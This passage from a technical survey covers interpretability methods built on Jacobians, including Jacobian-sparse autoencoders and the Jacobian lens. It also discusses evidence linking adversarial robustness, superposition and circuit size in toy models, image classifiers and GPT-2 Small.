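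They tested the method on open Pythia language models with up to 410 million parameters. The penalty greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries, and at moderate strength it made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Stronger penalties mainly damaged the reconstruction of the MLP's output. Rescaling the features alone could also reduce the number of entries above a fixed threshold.

Unlike JacHess, this work measured interpretability. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from the texts that activated it most, and another model used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active in other texts. The scores were about the same as for ordinary sparse autoencoders. Individual features were no easier to understand, so any benefit must come from having fewer connections to follow. Farnik and colleagues found the most strongly connected pairs of features generally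 interpretable, but they describe a proper interpretation as subtle and leave it to later work.

Slopes could be misleading here if they didn't predict the effect of a large change in an input feature. To check, Farnik and colleagues lowered active input features by 1, which is a large change when the median value is 2.5. In 97.7 per cent of the pairs, the slope predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly.

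Farnik and colleagues also applied the method to models whose weights they had reset to random values. The Jacobians were much sparser in the trained models, with or without the penalty, and the penalty helped the trained models more. This suggests that the sparse connections reflect something the models learned. The comparison is useful because, in earlier work they cite, ordinary sparse autoencoders received roughly equal interpretability scores on trained and random models.

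Farnik and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The method covers a single MLP, so it can't trace a computation through attention or across layers, and the direct formula applies to an older MLP design than most recent models use. The penalty also affects only the autoencoders and leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so the method can't make the model more robust or its activations smoother.

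### Reading activations through an average Jacobian

The Jacobian lens, a more recent method, uses Jacobians without penalising them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to translate a hidden activation into a ranked list of words. At each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. At the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$ turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the vector at earlier layers, but the results are often unreadable, possibly because those layers represent the same information differently.

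The Jacobian lens first converts the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ with the matrix

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where the average runs over a thousand prompts, all token positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. It then normalises $J_\ell h_\ell$ and multiplies it by $W_U$. The words with the highest scores are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

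When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed the parts of the activations that the lens picks out, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, so those parts affect its behaviour.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens is most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the model's depth, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

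An average Jacobian predicts the effect of a change in a particular prompt only if the Jacobians vary little between prompts. Suppose a unit step along some direction raises a word's score by 1 in one prompt and lowers it by 0.8 in another. The average effect is 0.1, so the lens gives this direction very little weight, even though it has a much larger effect on the score in each prompt.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, separate these influences. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

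$$\|J_\ell v\|=a\,\rho_\tau\,\rho_c,$$

where $a$ is the average size of the response, $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the response is across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. In the example above, with a single later position, $a=0.9$, $\rho_\tau=1$ and $\rho_c=0.11$, which gives the average of 0.1. The lens therefore favours directions with a strong and consistent effect.

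The average Jacobian can also have a different structure from every Jacobian that went into it. If one Jacobian stretches two directions by 4 and 1, and another stretches them by 1 and 4, the average stretches both by 2.5. Ostrow and colleagues compared 768 Jacobians with their average in each of four open language models, and found that the average's singular values differed from those of typical individual Jacobians.

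Gurnee and colleagues deliberately average Jacobians across prompts because they want to find what an activation generally makes the model likely to say. A single Jacobian also reflects how the model uses the activation in one particular prompt. With averaging, however, the lens can miss a concept whose effect depends heavily on context.

Training a model to be smoother might make the lens more accurate for individual prompts, but a plain Jacobian penalty is not an obvious way to achieve this. If the penalty made both responses in the example ten times smaller, they would be 0.1 and −0.08, but their average would shrink by the same factor and $\rho_c$ would still be 0.11. The lens's accuracy depends on how much the Jacobian changes from one input to another, and therefore on curvature, so the Hessian term in JacHess is a better candidate. However, that term penalises derivatives with respect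 to the embeddings, while the lens uses derivatives with respect to hidden activations. It also penalises curvature only near each training text, whereas the lens averages over very different prompts.

Making the Jacobian too consistent across inputs would harm the model. If the Jacobian from a hidden layer to the output were the same for every input, the remaining layers would compute a single linear map plus a constant, and they could not process a word differently depending on its context.

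Nobody seems to have tested the lens on models trained to be smoother. One could test this by fine-tuning the same model with and without JacHess, measuring how much the individual Jacobians differ from their mean, and checking how well the lens predicts the effect of changing an activation in new prompts.

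## Indirect evidence from adversarially trained networks

No published study seems to have trained a network with a hidden-layer Jacobian penalty and then tried to separate its features or trace its circuits. Researchers have tried these analyses on adversarially trained networks, which are also less sensitive to their inputs than ordinary networks. The results are relevant to Jacobian penalties because adversarial training with small perturbations approximates a penalty on the loss gradient. But the evidence is indirect, since adversarial training acts on the loss rather than on hidden activations and often uses perturbations too large for the approximation to hold.

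### Recognisable features in robust image classifiers

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) provided early support for the idea that robust networks are easier to understand in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They compared the activations of the layer just before the output in ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers. For each network, they adjusted the pixels of one photograph until its activations were close to those of a second photograph. The adjusted photograph often looked almost unchanged with the ordinary network, but came to resemble the second photograph with the robust one.

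When the size of the adjustment was limited, the robust network's activations came close to the target only after a change much larger than the perturbations used in training. Adversarial training had therefore made a hidden layer less sensitive, even to changes well beyond that size, although it acts only on the loss.

Engstrom and colleagues also adjusted images to activate a single hidden unit as strongly as possible, a technique called feature visualisation. Ordinary networks tend to produce meaningless patterns unless researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images. The robust networks produced recognisable features without them, and a given unit produced the same feature from different starting images. The feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

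These pictures show what activates a unit, but not how the network combines units to reach a decision. Part of the improvement may also come from the visualisation method, because it has to make large, visible changes to activate a unit in a network that barely responds to faint patterns.

### How small interferences add up

Robust networks have clearer features, possibly because they use less superposition. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others.

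Suppose a layer represents each feature $i$ by a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and its activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Reading feature $j$ by projecting onto its direction gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

This sum is the interference from other features, and it does little harm on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. If feature $j$ overlaps by 0.1 with each of 400 others, and five of those are active with strength 1, the interference is 0.5. The network can learn to subtract about that much.

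An attacker can raise each of the 400 features by 0.05, which adds $400 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 2$ to the reading of feature $j$. The length of this change, measured in feature strengths, is $\sqrt{400} \times 0.05 = 1$. A change of the same length to feature $j$ alone would raise its reading by only 1. The attack also looks like noise, since most of the 400 features are unrelated to feature $j$.

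*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper also predicted that robust networks would perform worse, because they would have to represent fewer features.

### Changing superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions. Their toy networks compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them:

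$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$. Its length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The squared Frobenius norm of $W$ is therefore roughly the number of represented features, and dividing it by the 20 hidden units gives features per dimension. For example, a network that represents 40 features has about 2 per dimension.

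Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by changing how often each feature was active in the training data. When features are rarely active together, overlapping features interfere with each other less often, so a network can represent more of them. They trained 30 networks with features active between 100 and 10 per cent of the time, then attacked each with perturbations a tenth as long as a typical input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

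They then trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. In the pair they examined in detail, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

Changing the sparsity also changes the attacked inputs, which could affect vulnerability by itself. Gorton and Lewis argue that this effect should work against their result, since inputs with fewer active features should be harder to attack. The robust networks were also often less vulnerable than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

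These networks reconstruct their inputs, whereas most adversarial attacks target classifiers. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) studied a simple classification task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The researchers could therefore recompute the correct class after every attack and count only attacks that made the network's answer wrong. When a linear network had as many hidden units as classes, it gave each class a direction perpendicular to the others, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With fewer units than classes, attacks succeeded, and robust accuracy fell as more classes shared the same number of units.

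In another test, they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, which is good evidence that the attacks exploited overlap between features. The perturbations also pointed almost exactly where their theory predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is less informative because, in a linear network, the gradient of the difference between two logits is the same for every input, so a gradient attack will largely follow it with or without superposition.

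Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in vision transformers with a narrow layer added before the output. For each attack, they compared changes in the logits of uninvolved classes with overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional layer is an extreme case, since it also reduced clean accuracy from 89 to 59 per cent. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can also be vulnerable for other reasons.

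### Conflicting results in larger image networks

Researchers cannot count overlapping features directly in a large network, because they don't know what its features are. Gorton and Lewis instead measured how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstructed the activations of ResNet18 classifiers. They used the adversarially trained ImageNet networks of Salman and colleagues, whose frozen features had transferred better to other tasks. With the same number of active SAE features, reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks.

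Gorton and Lewis interpret this as evidence of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. But a layer can also become easier to reconstruct because it contains less information. If all its activations lay near a single line, one SAE feature would reconstruct them well, even if the network had discarded many concepts. Networks trained to ignore small perturbations may lose fine detail in this way. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their measure is a proxy and that they could not change superposition in ResNet18 to test whether doing so affects robustness.

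Attacked images also activated more SAE features than clean ones. In the last group of layers, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under a multi-step PGD attack, but only to 128 under the single-step fast gradient sign method. This is consistent with attackers activating many interfering features, although an SAE trained on ordinary images may also behave erratically on attacked ones.

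Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. They calculated each SAE feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means features must share dimensions.

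They trained networks of different sizes on tasks of different difficulty. On two-class tasks, adversarial training increased the effective number of features by up to a factor of two. On ten-class tasks, it often reduced the number, by up to 60 per cent. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in the late layers rose by up to a factor of four. The increase in the late layers disappeared when they made the network a quarter as wide.

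Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features that defend against attacks, whereas one with little spare capacity must drop features. This could explain the difference from Gorton and Lewis's result, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes may leave less spare capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. The difference could also come from the measures used, since a network might use more features but arrange them with less overlap, which could make its activations easier to reconstruct.

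The reported increases do not necessarily mean more superposition. Bereska and colleagues express them relative to the ordinary network. A layer whose $F$ rises from a tenth to four tenths of its neurons still has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Some results remain unexplained, such as cases where mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them. But the findings contradict the prediction that robust networks always have fewer features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust networks may sometimes be easier to interpret because they replace shortcut features with more meaningful ones, rather than because they have fewer features.

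### Which features disappear

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used Gorton and Lewis's toy networks to find out which features adversarial training removes. At four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained networks ignored more features than the ordinary ones. Elimadi chose these levels because both kinds of network ignored most features when the data were less sparse and represented all of them when the data were much sparser.

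In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the values of 70 others by 0.2 to make them weak. The adversarially trained networks ignored exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while the ordinary networks represented all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

The experiment's design made this outcome likely. The attack was a tenth as long as the average input, and the strong features account for almost all of the input's length. At the highest sparsity level, an active weak feature has a value of about 0.19, while the attack has a length of nearly 1, several times more than an attacker needs to create or erase the feature. The experiment shows that adversarial training removes features too weak to survive the attack, but real features may not divide so clearly into weak and strong.

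Elimadi also reports that the ignored features had more harmful interference than the others. This result is harder to interpret, because the calculation first rescales every feature's direction to the same length. An ignored feature has weights close to zero, so its rescaled direction may consist mostly of small values left over from training.

### Circuits in a robust language model

Fewer or better-separated features would not necessarily make a network's computation simpler. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi continued training one copy of the pretrained model normally and six copies adversarially, each on the same billion tokens of web text. The attacks took ten steps in token-embedding space and could move each token by 5 to 10 per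 cent of the average embedding length, depending on the copy.

The main comparison used the most robust copy that passed a check for gradient masking. An attack raised its loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary copy. The two copies were 99.4 and 99.6 per cent accurate at indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with the right name. A difference in their circuits would therefore not simply reflect a loss of this ability.

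Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer of each copy, with the same dictionary size and the same average number of active features. Reconstruction error was 2.65 per cent lower for the robust copy, a small difference but larger than the variation between three SAE training runs. At the positions of the names and the final word, 1,196 SAE features were active in the robust copy and 1,612 in the ordinary one. In the robust copy, 276 features accounted for 90 per cent of the total attribution, compared with 343 in the ordinary one.

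These results agree with Gorton and Lewis's, but they do not rule out that the robust copy contains less information. The variation in its activations was more concentrated in a few directions. Its score also fell from 0.67 to 0.44 on another task, in which the model must complete a date range with a later year and zero means no useful preference. Across the seven copies, the score fell steadily as robustness increased.

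To measure circuits, Elimadi divided the model into attention heads and MLPs with 32,491 connections, or edges, between them. A gradient-based method ranked the edges by their estimated effect on the choice of name. Elimadi kept the $k$ highest-ranked edges as they were and gave all the others the values they had in a prompt with the two names swapped. If $Y$ is the correct name's lead over the wrong one in logits, the circuit's faithfulness is

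$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}) - Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{original}) - Y(\text{swapped})}.$$

If the original prompt gives a lead of 4, the swapped prompt gives −4 and the circuit gives 2.4, the circuit's faithfulness is 6.4/8, or 80 per cent. The table shows the results for the two copies.

| Edges kept | Ordinary, faithfulness (%) | Robust, faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 20 |
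| 512 | 73 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 91 |
| 2,000 | 89 | 97 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 92 |
| 8,000 | 91 | 98 |
| 16,000 | 98 | 99 |

The ordinary copy first reached 90 per cent faithfulness with 4,000 edges and 95 per cent with 16,000, while the robust copy needed 1,000 and 2,000. At 70 per cent, however, the ordinary copy needed 512 edges and the robust copy 1,000, and at 80 and 85 per cent both needed the same number. Elimadi does not regard a set of edges below 85 per cent as a faithful circuit, so the high thresholds matter most for the claim that robust models have smaller circuits.

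The size of the advantage depends heavily on how it is measured. At 1,000 edges, the copies differ in faithfulness by only 4 percentage points, but the ordinary copy's faithfulness then barely changes as edges are added, so this small gap becomes a fourfold difference in the number of edges needed. The robust copy's faithfulness also falls from 97 to 92 per cent when the circuit grows from 2,000 to 4,000 edges. If a circuit had to stay above 95 per cent as more edges were added, the robust copy would need 8,000 edges instead of 2,000, and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold.

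All six adversarially trained copies needed fewer edges than the ordinary one at 90 and 95 per cent faithfulness, although they were all compared with the same ordinary copy. In a new pair trained on a different collection of web text, the robust copy needed 1,000 edges at 90 per cent and 2,000 at 95 per cent, while the ordinary copy needed 4,000 and 8,000. The robust copy also needed fewer edges at 70 per cent, so the ordinary model's advantage at low faithfulness is less consistent than the robust model's advantage at high faithfulness.

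This is the most relevant evidence so far on whether a less sensitive language model is easier to analyze, but it comes from a single author, one small model and one task on which the copies were equally capable. Elimadi measured circuits on one set of 200 prompts and did not repeat the ordinary training run to see how much circuit size varied. Even the smaller circuits contain at least 1,000 edges, and nobody tested whether people could understand them more easily.

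### How stable SAE readings are

Much of this evidence depends on SAEs, whose active features can change sharply after a small edit to the input. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) attacked SAEs trained on the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 language models by changing or adding a single token. After an attack, only about 20 to 30 per cent of the most active features were still among the most active. Other attacks nearly doubled the overlap between the attacked text's features and those of an unrelated text.

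Linear probes on the language models' own activations were much more stable. They detected broad concepts, such as whether a request was harmful or a review was positive. After the attacks, the share of examples in which they missed the concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and often by less than 1. However, the attacks targeted the SAEs, so this doesn't show that probes would withstand an attack designed for them. Each probe also measures only one direction, and the activations may have changed in others.

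Even replacing one word with a synonym left only 66 to 73 per cent of the most active SAE features in place, although it never switched the individual features that Li and colleagues tracked on or off. A small change in activations can change which SAE features are active. If two features with strengths of 0.51 and 0.50 are candidates for the last active place, a change of little more than 0.01 can swap them.

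Making the language model smoother might reduce these changes, because its activations would move less after an edit. But the SAE's own thresholds would remain, and a single-token edit is a large step in embedding space. Li and colleagues did not test adversarially trained language models, so it is unknown whether SAE readings would be more stable for those models.

### What may carry over to Jacobian penalties

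The comparison with a Jacobian penalty is clearest in the toy networks. Their hidden activations are $h = Wx$, so the Jacobian of the hidden layer is $W$, and the contractive penalty $\|W\|_F^2$ is exactly 20 times the number of features per dimension. The network also uses $W$ to reconstruct the input, so it can't avoid the penalty by rescaling. A strong enough penalty would have to reduce superposition, as measured by features per dimension.

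A Jacobian penalty would probably remove weak features first, as adversarial training did, because they have the lowest variance. The strong features in Elimadi's toy data have 900 times the variance of the weak ones. The loss of weak features, including important ones, is therefore the adversarial training result most likely to also occur with a Jacobian penalty.

A Frobenius penalty does not directly discourage overlap between the features that remain. For two features with directions of length 1, the squared Frobenius norm is 2 whether the directions are perpendicular or identical. The spectral norm is 1 if they are perpendicular and about 1.41 if they are identical, because an attacker can then combine both features to move the activations further. Training against the worst perturbation of the hidden layer would therefore favour separate directions. With the Frobenius penalty, which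 measures the average case, any pressure to separate them would have to come from the rest of the training objective.

In a classifier, a Jacobian penalty could also improve robustness without separating any features, and so without making the classifier easier to interpret. A less sensitive hidden layer makes the logits less sensitive too, even if the class directions overlap as much as before.

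Contraction might even increase overlap. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with no narrow layer and varying amounts of weight decay. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between class overlaps and the effects of attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A classifier still has to distinguish all ten classes, so it may have to fit them into fewer dimensions. For a linear encoder, the contractive penalty is the same as weight decay, so it could have a similar effect. But the two differ in deep networks, and the correlation measures how closely attacks follow the overlaps rather than how often they succeed.

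The number of features and the size of the Jacobian may also move in opposite directions. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half on a set of artificial logic problems. Dropout increased the Jacobian norm in Hoffman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The networks and tasks differed, so this is only a hint, but it is a reason to measure both quantities in the same network.

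An experiment to separate these explanations could start with the 100-feature toy networks, where the true features are known. Researchers would train them normally, with a Frobenius penalty on the hidden Jacobian, with a spectral penalty on it, and adversarially. They would adjust the strengths of the last three methods to give the same clean reconstruction error, then compare the networks' number of features, feature overlap and vulnerability. If the spectral penalty and adversarial training reduced overlap more than the Frobenius penalty did, protection against the worst case would matter more than low average sensitivity.

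The next step would be to repeat Elimadi's GPT-2 experiment and add a copy trained with a penalty on the hidden Jacobian with respect to the token embeddings. The penalised and adversarially trained copies should perform equally well on the chosen tasks and have the same average hidden Jacobian norm, after adjusting for the scale of the activations. Each type of training would need several runs, and the circuits would need to be measured on several sets of prompts. If both copies had smaller circuits than the ordinary model, lower sensitivity would be a likely cause. If only the adversarially trained copy did, the benefit would have to come from something the Jacobian norm does not measure, such as resistance to larger perturbations or a different choice of features.
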